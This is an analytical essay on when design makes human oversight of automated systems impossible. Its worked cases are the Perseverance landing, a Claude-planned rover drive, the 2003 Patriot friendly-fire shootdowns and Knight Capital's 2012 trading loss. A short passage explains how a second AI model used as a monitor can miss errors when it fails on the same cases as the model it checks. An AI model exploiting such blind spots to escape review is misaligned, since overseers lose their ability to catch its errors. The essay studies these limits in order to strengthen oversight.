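# How the design of an automated system can make human oversight impossible

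## How to work out whether a person could have stepped in

Human oversight of an automated system means that people can see what it does, judge it, and change or stop it when needed. Simple arithmetic can largely answer whether a person could have stopped an automated system. The calculation uses a few times and rates, some of which are hard to measure, and gives a rough answer. That is often enough, because in many cases the figures being compared are far apart.

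### The time condition

Before a person can stop a system, somebody or some alarm has to detect that something is wrong. The signal has to reach a person who can act on it. That person has to understand what is happening, decide what to do and do it. Each step takes time, and human oversight can work in the moment only if

time to detect + deliver the signal + understand + decide + act < decision window

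The sum on the left is the response time. The decision window runs from the first usable sign of a wrong action until it is too late for anyone to prevent the harm. When the system is far away, delivery time counts twice, because the warning has to reach the person and the command has to reach the system.

In an invented example, a billing program prepares a batch of wrong bills, which goes out to customers four minutes after the first error appears in a log. An alarm picks up the error after one minute and takes another two to reach the engineer on call, who needs five minutes to understand the error, two to decide what to do and one to block the batch. The whole response takes eleven minutes, but the bills go out after four. Even if the engineer decided instantly, the response would take nine minutes, so training people to decide faster would not stop the bills in time.

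Nuclear engineers have made this calculation for decades, and Kohlhepp (2005) describes the procedure in a thesis on the software that American plants use for it. Analysts take the total time from the start of an accident to the point where an action can no longer succeed, and subtract the time the action takes. The remainder is the time the crew has to recognise the problem and choose a response. If the total time is too short for the action, the analysts count the action as failed and calculate no further.

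Some systems do their harm bit by bit, and then a late response still saves something. The harm done before the stop is roughly

harm ≈ rate of harm × response time

A program that wrongly pays out $100 a minute costs $1,500 if people need fifteen minutes to stop it. The estimate must also include any time that passes before the first usable sign. If nothing looks odd until the next morning, twelve hours later, the loss is already $72,000. The estimate assumes a steady rate, so it is too low if the fault spreads. It is no use for a system that does all its damage in one act, such as a Patriot missile battery firing at the wrong aircraft, where only the window for stepping in matters.

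### The chance that people respond in time

The time condition treats response time as a single number, but people vary. One crew sees the problem at once and another reads the same dials for three minutes. In 1984 G. W. Hannaman and colleagues proposed a way to handle this for nuclear control rooms, the human cognitive reliability correlation. It estimates the probability P that a crew has still not responded after a time t:

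P = exp( −[ (t/T − γ) / η ]^β )

T is the median response time, the time by which half of all crews have responded. The result therefore depends mainly on the ratio of available time to median time. The other three parameters set the shape of the curve. γ is the minimum lag before anyone responds, η stretches the curve along the time axis, and β controls how steeply it falls. For well-practised actions, which Hannaman's group called skill-based, the values were γ = 0.7, η = 0.407 and β = 1.2. Actions that follow written rules and actions that crews must reason out from scratch each had their own values.

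At a ratio of 1, the bracket is (1 − 0.7)/0.407 = 0.74. Raising that to the power 1.2 gives 0.69, so P is 0.50. This is true by construction, since half of all crews are slower than the median. A window just long enough for the typical response therefore gives people no better than even odds of responding in time.

At a ratio of 2, the term in brackets is 3.19, raising it to its exponent gives 4.03, and P is about 0.018. Doubling the available time therefore cuts the chance of failure from one in two to about one in 56.

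Hannaman's own example was a crew that had 79 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic shutdown failed. The median response time was 25 seconds, which the analysts raised to 32 to allow for stress. The crew therefore had 2.47 times the adjusted median, which gave a failure chance of about 0.3%. This result depends heavily on the median. If the true adjusted median had been 40 seconds, the same formula would have given about 2%, nearly seven times as much.

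The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, tested this model by running real operating crews through 40 accident scenarios in full-scale simulators. Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988), in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, judged the basic hypotheses "partially valid" and asked for more work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the evidence in 2006, and its *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* reports that the experiments did not support the separate curves for the three types of behaviour or the adjustments for experience, stress and the quality of the controls. The review calls use of the original model "not defensible".

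So the 1.8% above is an illustration of the method and nothing more. EPRI kept the ratio and replaced the curve with a simpler one:

P = 1 − Φ( ln(t/T) / σ )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, available in tables, and σ measures how much crews differ from one another. t is only the time left for diagnosis, after subtracting the time needed to carry out the action. At a ratio of 1, the chance of failure is again 50%, whatever σ is. At a ratio of 2, it is about 4% if σ is 0.4 and about 19% if σ is 0.8. For a quick and cautious first pass, EPRI offered a screening curve that gives a 50% chance of failure even at a ratio of 2 and falls to 1% only at a ratio of 10.

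Estimates for the same ratio therefore range from 2% to 50%, which is too wide to support fine distinctions. The formula is also unreliable for long time windows. With σ at 0.4 and a ratio of 10, it gives a failure probability of about four in a billion, which is not credible for any person. EPRI itself warned that extending the curve to long times could be "extremely optimistic".

NRC also objected that the data behind the new curve are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the fit, and that the method counts only the failure to respond in time. The method assumes that a crew with enough time will reach the right diagnosis. That assumption matters a good deal when the method is applied to AI, where a reviewer may respond promptly and approve the wrong thing. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes that failure more likely,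 and extra time alone will not fix it.

The constants also differ between tasks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Human Reliability Test and Identification of HCR Model Basic Parameters*, collected about 8,000 timings of students and technicians doing simple tasks such as pressing switches, plugging in connectors and filling in a form. They fitted the original type of curve and got values of β from 1.8 to 6.9, compared with Hannaman's 1.2. A company that wanted such a curve for engineers who supervise software agents would have to time its own engineers. Asking them to estimate their response times would not be enough, since Kohlhepp notes that experts' estimates often turn out to be wrong when the crew is observed in a simulator. A later NRC method, IDHEAS, includes a model for the uncertainty in the times themselves.

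The ratio of the time available to the median response time is still useful. People will probably fail if they have less time than the median, and have about an even chance if they have roughly the median. A designer who wants to rely on them should allow several times the median.

### The workload condition

A reviewer may have plenty of time for one decision and none for a thousand. Review capacity, the number of decisions that the available people can properly examine in a given time, sets a limit of its own:

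arrivals per hour × time per review < reviewer hours available per hour

Suppose a company runs 50 AI agents, each taking 20 consequential actions an hour, and a proper review takes two minutes. Each hour, the agents take 1,000 actions, which need 2,000 minutes, or 33.3 hours, of review. The company needs 34 reviewers working without a break, because 33 could review only 990 of the 1,000 actions, adding ten to the backlog every hour. To cover every hour of the week with people on 40-hour contracts, it would have to employ about 143 reviewers.

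Items can still wait a long time when the workload is just under the limit, because actions arrive in clumps and some reviews take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, if a single reviewer averages two minutes an item and is busy half the time, the average wait is two minutes. At 90% busy it is 18 minutes, and at 99% it is more than three hours. Waits are much shorter when a large team shares one queue. With 34 reviewers the average wait in the example is about two and a half minutes, and with 40 it is a few seconds. But these figures assume that the agents act independently, and a shared fault that trips all fifty at once breaks that assumption when the reviewers are most needed.

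Response time also includes waiting time, so an overloaded team can fail the time condition even if each member works fast. When that happens with people in the loop, where the system does not act until a person approves, work piles up and the agents wait. With people on the loop, where the system acts unless a person stops it, the action goes ahead before anyone has looked at it.

Alternatively, the company can shorten the reviews. If it hires four reviewers and insists that they clear the queue, each action gets about 14 seconds. The same shortage of reviewer time explains why some insurance offices and military targeting cells have reviews that last only a few seconds. The result is nominal review, a formal approval step that gives the reviewer no real chance to find an error.

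Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, makes the same point without numbers. He argues that people who live and work among many automated processes will have neither the capacity nor the time to watch each one closely, so designers should plan for occasional intervention. That is sensible, but oversight then depends on choosing the right occasions to intervene.

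### A channel to the system and a way to undo what it did

A person who cannot reach the system cannot step in, however much time or staff they have. Herrmann uses the example of a car that parks itself. A driver who stands nearby and sees a group of small children coming can pause the car until they have passed. An owner who has walked away from a driverless car cannot see what is near it or pause it.

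A person needs more than a stop button to be able to step in. According to Herrmann, people need a selective view of what the process is doing, a clear display of what they can do, and controls that let them quickly start an intervention, end it and sometimes undo it. They also need to know enough about the system to predict what the intervention will do. For example, if a self-parking car rolls towards the roots of a tree, the person needs to know whether its camera is dirty or it has no means of recognising tree roots at all.

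Whether an action can be undone matters most, because a person has longer to step in if it can. Deleting a file takes a fraction of a second, which is too fast for anyone to intervene, but if a backup keeps the file for thirty days, a person has thirty days to restore it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists reversibility and time-criticality among five criteria for how much autonomy to give an AI system, along with the size of the consequences, how easily people can verify the result, and exposure to attackers. Reversibility and time-criticality need to be considered together, because an urgent action is a fair candidate for automation if people can reverse it, but the decision is much harder if they can't.

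Undoing an action also has limits. A bank can recall a payment only until the recipient has spent the money. If an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment and corrects the mistake a month later, the patient has still gone a month without the treatment. Somebody also has to find the error while it can still be reversed, so the calculation has to include detection time.

### What delay, preset limits and reversibility change

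A designer who finds that people cannot keep up has other options than hiring more of them.

Delay lengthens the window. If the billing program has to hold each batch for ten minutes, the window grows from four minutes to fourteen. Detection, delivery and the final action take four of those minutes, which leaves ten for seven minutes of thinking. The resulting ratio of 1.4 is better than before but still not comfortable. A half-hour hold raises it above 4. Delay doesn't change the workload, though. The company with 50 agents would still need its 34 reviewers, and with a ten-minute hold it would have about 167 actions pending at any moment. In air defence, where the threat keeps approaching during the delay, a hold may be worse than no hold.

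A machine can enforce limits that people set in advance, which caps the harm however slowly people respond. With a $500 limit, the program that pays out $100 a minute stops after five minutes, even if nobody responds. Limits can also reduce how much people have to review. If the agents have only narrow permissions for most of their actions, people can review only the rest.

People can review reversible actions afterwards by checking a sample. The table shows the combined effect of the changes for the 50 agents if limits make 800 of the 1,000 hourly actions safe enough to leave unreviewed, people can undo half of the remaining 200, and reviewers later check one in ten of those reversible actions.

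| Arrangement | Reviews per hour | Minutes of work per hour | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 2,000 | 34 |
| Hold every action for ten minutes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 34 |
| Preset limits cover 800 actions | 200 | 400 | 7 |
| The same, with undoable actions sampled later | 110 | 220 | 4 |

Whether 4 people are enough, rather than 34, depends on how accurately the actions are sorted. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions are harmless and which ones people can undo in practice, and an error in that decision affects every action it covers.

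Companies can also let a second AI model choose which actions people should see. Ghanem explains that this can go wrong when both models fail on the same cases. Suppose one model errs in a tenth of cases and the checking model misses a tenth of those errors. One case in a hundred slips through if the two fail independently, but one in ten does if both fail on the same difficult tenth. Models that share training data or derive from the same earlier model may well fail together. Ghanem cites measurements on pairs of models that suggest this, but treats the wider claim, about models that build, defend and test the same software, as an untested hypothesis.

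### Mars

When NASA landed the rover Perseverance on Mars on 18 February 2021, the time condition could not hold, whoever was at the controls. According to the press kit from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the rover, the descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground would last about seven minutes, and a radio signal from Mars would take 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth.

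Seven minutes after the spacecraft enters the atmosphere, the rover has either landed or crashed. News of the entry reaches Earth more than four minutes after that. NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* (2021) also states that the rover is already on the ground when the team hears of the entry. A command sent back at once would arrive 22 minutes and 44 seconds after entry, almost 16 minutes too late, even with no time allowed for understanding the signal or deciding what to do. The published schedule is consistent with a seven-minute descent. Spaceflight Now's *What to expect during Perseverance's landing on Mars* listed the entry signal as arriving on Earth at 3:48 p.m. Eastern time and the landing signal at 3:55.

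A NASA orbiter passed overhead to relay detailed data from the descent, and CBS News described flight engineers who could only sit and watch the data come in, 11 minutes old. The engineers could see and judge the landing but could not change or stop it, and human oversight requires all of these abilities.

All the human judgement therefore came beforehand. The spacecraft had to carry every command with it, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021). People chose the crater, and the flight plan left room for two last course corrections in the final 45 days. After that the spacecraft worked from its own measurements. It used its calculated distance to the target to decide when to open the parachute. A camera and a computer worked out its position to within about 40 metres in less than ten seconds. The spacecraft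 then picked the safest landing spot within reach, and could move the touchdown point by up to 600 metres. At 20 metres above the ground it began to lower the rover on cords, which it cut when it sensed the touchdown.

The landing succeeded, and NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Perseverance Rover Provides Front-Row Seat to Landing* shows it on video, from the parachute to the dust of the crater floor. This was a structural loss of oversight, one that follows from how people build and deploy a system, without anyone trying to evade oversight. Accepting that loss was reasonable. Distance left no alternative except not going, the machine had one narrow task with its events in a known order, and a failure would have destroyed a rover but killed nobody. Few systems on Earth that run too fast for their operators meet all three conditions.

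Distance is just as much of an obstacle to driving the same rover, but people can step in before a drive starts. On 8 and 10 December 2025 Perseverance made the first AI-planned drives on another planet, covering 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude, a model made by Anthropic, used images from orbit and slope data to set the waypoints that human planners normally set. A signal took about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody could steer it during the drive. But the rover could stay parked while engineers checked the plan, so the decision window stayed open until they sent the commands. Before sending them, the engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

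The drivers also reviewed the route themselves. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they made only minor changes. They adjusted the route in one narrow corridor because pictures taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Claude had not seen those pictures, so the drivers' review was more useful than a second look at the same images. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did an earlier rover, Spirit, in 2009.

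The engineers expect Claude to halve the time that route planning takes, and Anthropic presents this as a chance to fit in more drives, which would mean more plans to check. The workload condition is easy to meet for one rover with a team of specialists and a plan that can wait until they have finished checking it.

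## The Patriot missile system in Iraq, 2003

An air-defence crew has to decide whether to fire while the target is approaching. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, therefore has a mode in which it fires without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

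### Semi-automatic and automatic

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit at screens. A battalion command centre coordinates the batteries. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has studied the system since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's work on its crews after the shootdowns. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew adds whatever it knows from other sources, then works out whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow a shot.

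Up to this point the two modes are alike. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until the operator authorises it, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, so the person is on the loop. In both modes the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are only one step apart on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces. Semi-automatic mode matches level five, where the computer acts if the operator approves. Automatic mode matches level six, where the operator has a limited time to veto. If the crew is confused, distracted or slow, Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

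The Army accepts that risk because ballistic missiles are fast. Riggs (2004), a television journalist who spent weeks with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, reports in *Blue On Blue* that the Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, or about a kilometre a second. If a radar detected such a missile 60 kilometres away (an invented figure), it would arrive in a minute. The interceptor would need part of that minute to reach the missile, and the crew would have to read the track, check it, decide and act in the rest. Hawley, who has spent much of his career warning about automatic mode, agrees that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person in the loop. He also thinks a mass attack would overwhelm any crew that tried to approve each shot.

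### From Safeguard to Patriot

One of the Patriot contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Safeguard, which was briefly in service in the 1970s, was designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to engage, the computer controlled the rest of the battle. There was little else at that altitude that it could mistake for a missile, and commanders would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war.

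Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of other traffic. Hawley's early studies suggested that the borrowed logic handled unusual or ambiguous situations too badly for use against aircraft. It also gave the crew few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the Gulf War of 1991 crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. The Army was delighted with the results and kept using the mode, but Patriot's record in the war is disputed. According to an NBC News story, reprinted by NBC News Clone as *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80%, while Congress's auditors later found that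 Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against the new practice, but could not interest the people who developed the system and its training. Over the following years, the Army put less experienced people in its Patriot crews and gave them less training.

### The Tornado

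At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The battery's equipment sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

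The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the long chain of causes that the British board of inquiry found. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. A second, unencrypted set of identification codes, which all coalition aircraft used, might have helped, but nobody had loaded it at the battery. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

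The board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. The phrase refers to the battery working cut off from its headquarters, not to automatic mode. According to the board, the crew launched the missile, so a person made the decision.

Estimates of how long the crew had to decide differ. The board puts it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts it at less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different moments. Ten seconds is hardly enough to read a screen and press a button, and even with a minute to ask a question or two, the crew had little means of getting an answer. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the Tornado had been a real missile, waiting might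 have killed the crew. Approval under those conditions was close to a formality, even though the soldiers were trying to do their job.

### The second look

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to check each target again before a battery fired. They improvised by leaving the batteries in automatic mode and putting the launchers on standby. The computer could still pick a target and start an engagement, but no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

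On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's F-18 as he flew back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a raid over south-central Iraq. One Patriot battery had reported an incoming ballistic missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported it too and calculated that the missile was heading for the second battery itself. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the two reports made everyone, including the command centre, more confident. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Two radars of the same type had produced the same error, and the operators took their agreement for independent confirmation.

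The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at the command centre, then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to be prepared to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready engaged the target by itself. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile near the predicted point but found White's aircraft instead.

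A single order both prepared the launchers and authorised the shot. The batteries could not fire until the director gave that order, but once he had, they would fire unless somebody intervened almost at once. In semi-automatic mode, ready launchers would still have needed approval to fire, which would have given the director the pause he wanted.

The crew could have called up data on the track's speed, which would have shown whether it was moving like a missile or like an aircraft. Riggs reports that the interceptors launched before anyone could look. According to his sources, another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles further south, also saw its screen begin to show White's wingman as a missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but it was further from the supposed threat and had more time. Its officers examined the flight data and held their fire, and the second F-18 returned safely. Because the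 two batteries faced much the same error on the same night, the comparison is close to an experiment on the effect of having more time to decide, though it rests on unnamed sources.

Accounts of the launch differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently. In US Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News Clone, the centre violated procedure by ordering the battery "to launch status". Of the three, Central Command's wording fits Hawley's account best, and his team had read the inquiry documents. Better evidence is unlikely to turn up, since Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

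### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, studied Patriot's whole record in the war and called its missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the Board judged the ninth a probable success. The missiles were easier to intercept in some ways, because they were slower than some and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. But their short range made the task harder, as did commanders' wish to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. The intercepts saved soldiers' lives, and any judgement of automatic mode has to take that into account.

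The Board also found that Mode IV, the encrypted system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly, had performed very poorly, which surprised nobody who had seen it in exercises. The Board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the fault permanently. The Army had already conceded in a briefing that electronic identification had "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar planes also shared too little information for anyone to have a full picture of the sky. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one, fired on it and damaged its radar.

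According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a Patriot battery in Jordan had problems with the false tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. Riggs was in a command post there when a Raytheon employee burst in, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly brought down an F-18.

Even rare errors become likely when a system has enough chances to make them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while about 60 Patriot units were operating. If each unit had classified each flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million classifications of friendly aircraft, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three dangerous mistakes. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so a track that looked like a missile needed careful checking.

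The two shootdowns amount to only one for every 20,500 sorties, which is the rate a pilot planning a flight would care about. But US Patriot units carried out only eleven engagements, so 18% of the times they fired, they fired at their own side. An operator deciding whether to fire needs this second rate.

The Board's third criticism was that the operating protocol was largely automatic and operators had learned to trust the software. This design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq about one missile arrived every three days on average. That workload did not justify automatic operation, although the short time available to respond to each missile was still a reason for it. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

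### A crew that can only agree

Hawley goes further than the Board, arguing that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whichever mode the crew selects. If operators have learned to accept whatever the screen shows, their approval adds nothing to the computer's decision. The Tornado shootdown fits this argument well, since a person launched the missile but the outcome was the same as if the system had fired automatically.

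The Army's own inquiry also found fault with the training. Its board criticised "rote drills" that taught crews to carry out routines quickly, and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to so limited a standard. Hawley reports that the culture was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had met the Army's training standard, but that standard was too low. The British board described the crew as fully trained, yet added that their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

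Much of this argument appeared twenty years before the war, in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, argued that designers install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account, and then ask a person to check that it is deciding well. She called this an impossible task. Nobody can check such decisions in real time. The person can only judge whether they look acceptable, and the designers installed the computer because they thought human judgement was not good enough.

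Bainbridge added that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory for help keeping crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge also saw that skills fade without use, and that operators who rarely intervene never build up the knowledge they need when they have to. The most successful automation may therefore need the most training, but after 1991 the Army treated Patriot's apparent success as a reason to train crews less.

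Hawley and colleagues cite Bainbridge on several of these points in a report that grew out of the ignored 1992 paper. Hawley has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board and the Army's inquiry reached similar conclusions about trust and training. A technical specialist on the inquiry also told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

Whether better training would have been enough is less certain. Alpha's officers showed that people could catch the error, and so did the crew of Echo, the battery that had shot down White. The day after that shooting, Echo's screens showed fifteen missiles at once while its link to the command centre was down. The crew had authority to fire but did not, because it no longer trusted the system. Alpha had extra time, and Echo had just learned that the screen could be wrong, which training could have taught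 it sooner. But similar mistakes were still frequent in a 2006 test of upgraded software, after the Army had begun to make changes. Hawley himself has come to doubt that anyone knows what adequate training for this job would be. Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If that proved impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised not building the system.

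### The proposed reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case. It held that he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, that their commanders had encouraged it, and that almost everyone shared their beliefs about the system's reliability. He doubted that the crews knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

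The timing also counts in the director's favour. White radioed that he saw the missiles launch, and his father said Navy officials told him they destroyed the plane in less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, find out that the track was false and get an abort command to the battery. The time condition applies here too, because very little time was available.

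Central Command found that the centre had violated launch procedures, and the director gave the order that released the missiles, so there is a case against him too. But the board wanted to reprimand him for what he failed to do after the launch. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want anyone punished. Investigators of the Tornado shootdown had found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

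### Permission from outside

After a Patriot battery shot down an F-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. The controller was outside the battery, away from the screen that had misled the crew.

The rule also slowed the response. A battery had to send a request, and the controller had to understand it, decide and reply, all within a window that had been too short for the crew alone. Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight. No battery fired again during the campaign. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the safeguard would have done. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

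Under a later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The rule sensibly keeps people in the loop where there is usually more time, but it relies on the computer to classify targets correctly. In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F-18 as a ballistic missile, so this rule would have put both aircraft in the group that crews typically engage in automatic mode.

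### Golden Dome and the rules on human judgement

Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system for the United States, presents the same choice on a larger scale. It is to link Patriot with other interceptors and sensors, and the president wants capabilities in place by the summer of 2028. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in August 2026 that operators would be able to select how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He expects them to use more as a fight speeds up, because people will not be able to keep up with events (*Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test*, Defense Daily).

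An adjustable setting is an improvement on Patriot's all-or-nothing switch, and Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better when they could shift tasks to and from the machine than when the division was fixed. But it also gives operators more settings to lose track of. In 2003 the system had only two modes, and a tactical director still misjudged what his order would do. If operators turn up the automation as the fight gets faster, they will also have the least control when the sky is most crowded and confusing. They would need to decide in calmer conditions which settings are acceptable against which threats, and the displays would have to make the current setting impossible to miss.

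US policy does not rule any of this out. Directive 3000.09 has been the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. When the Department of Defense updated it in January 2023, the department said the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes the directive as sorting weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon.

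CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the bill would also require systems to let commanders and operators keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force.

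Whether a system meets the standard depends on when a person has to exercise judgement. The War on the Rocks article places that judgement before deployment, when an accountable person authorises the use of force. On that view, an officer who sets Golden Dome to fully automated in advance has already exercised it. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the same standard as requiring that commanders and operators can understand the system, intervene and override it. Patriot had an abort control in 2003 and would nominally have met that test. Hawley saw the same problem with an older requirement for "positive human control". Nobody ever clearly defined the term, and officials often treated the requirement as met if somebody was sitting at the console.

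## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading, 2012

Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, also had people monitoring its automated system. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order system began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for, and senior staff saw the positions growing as the market opened. They had 45 minutes to act, compared with seconds, or a minute at best, for a Patriot crew. In that time the system took on positions that cost the firm more than $460 million.

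The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) settled the case, and Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Part of that trading went through an automatic router, SMARS, which split customers' orders into pieces. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100 shares each to different exchanges. Traders call the customer's order the parent order and the pieces child orders.

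An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted shares as trades went through and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the software and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg ran again, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

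In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that determined which code handled it. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" could only start the new code. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

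When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

### Ten million dollars a minute

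The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. In other stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would need to buy back.

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Knight probably lost money more slowly at first and faster later, because its staff accidentally spread the fault to more servers.

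No one could have reviewed the trades individually. They averaged nearly 1,500 a second, so Knight would have needed nearly 1,500 reviewers even if each could check one trade every second.

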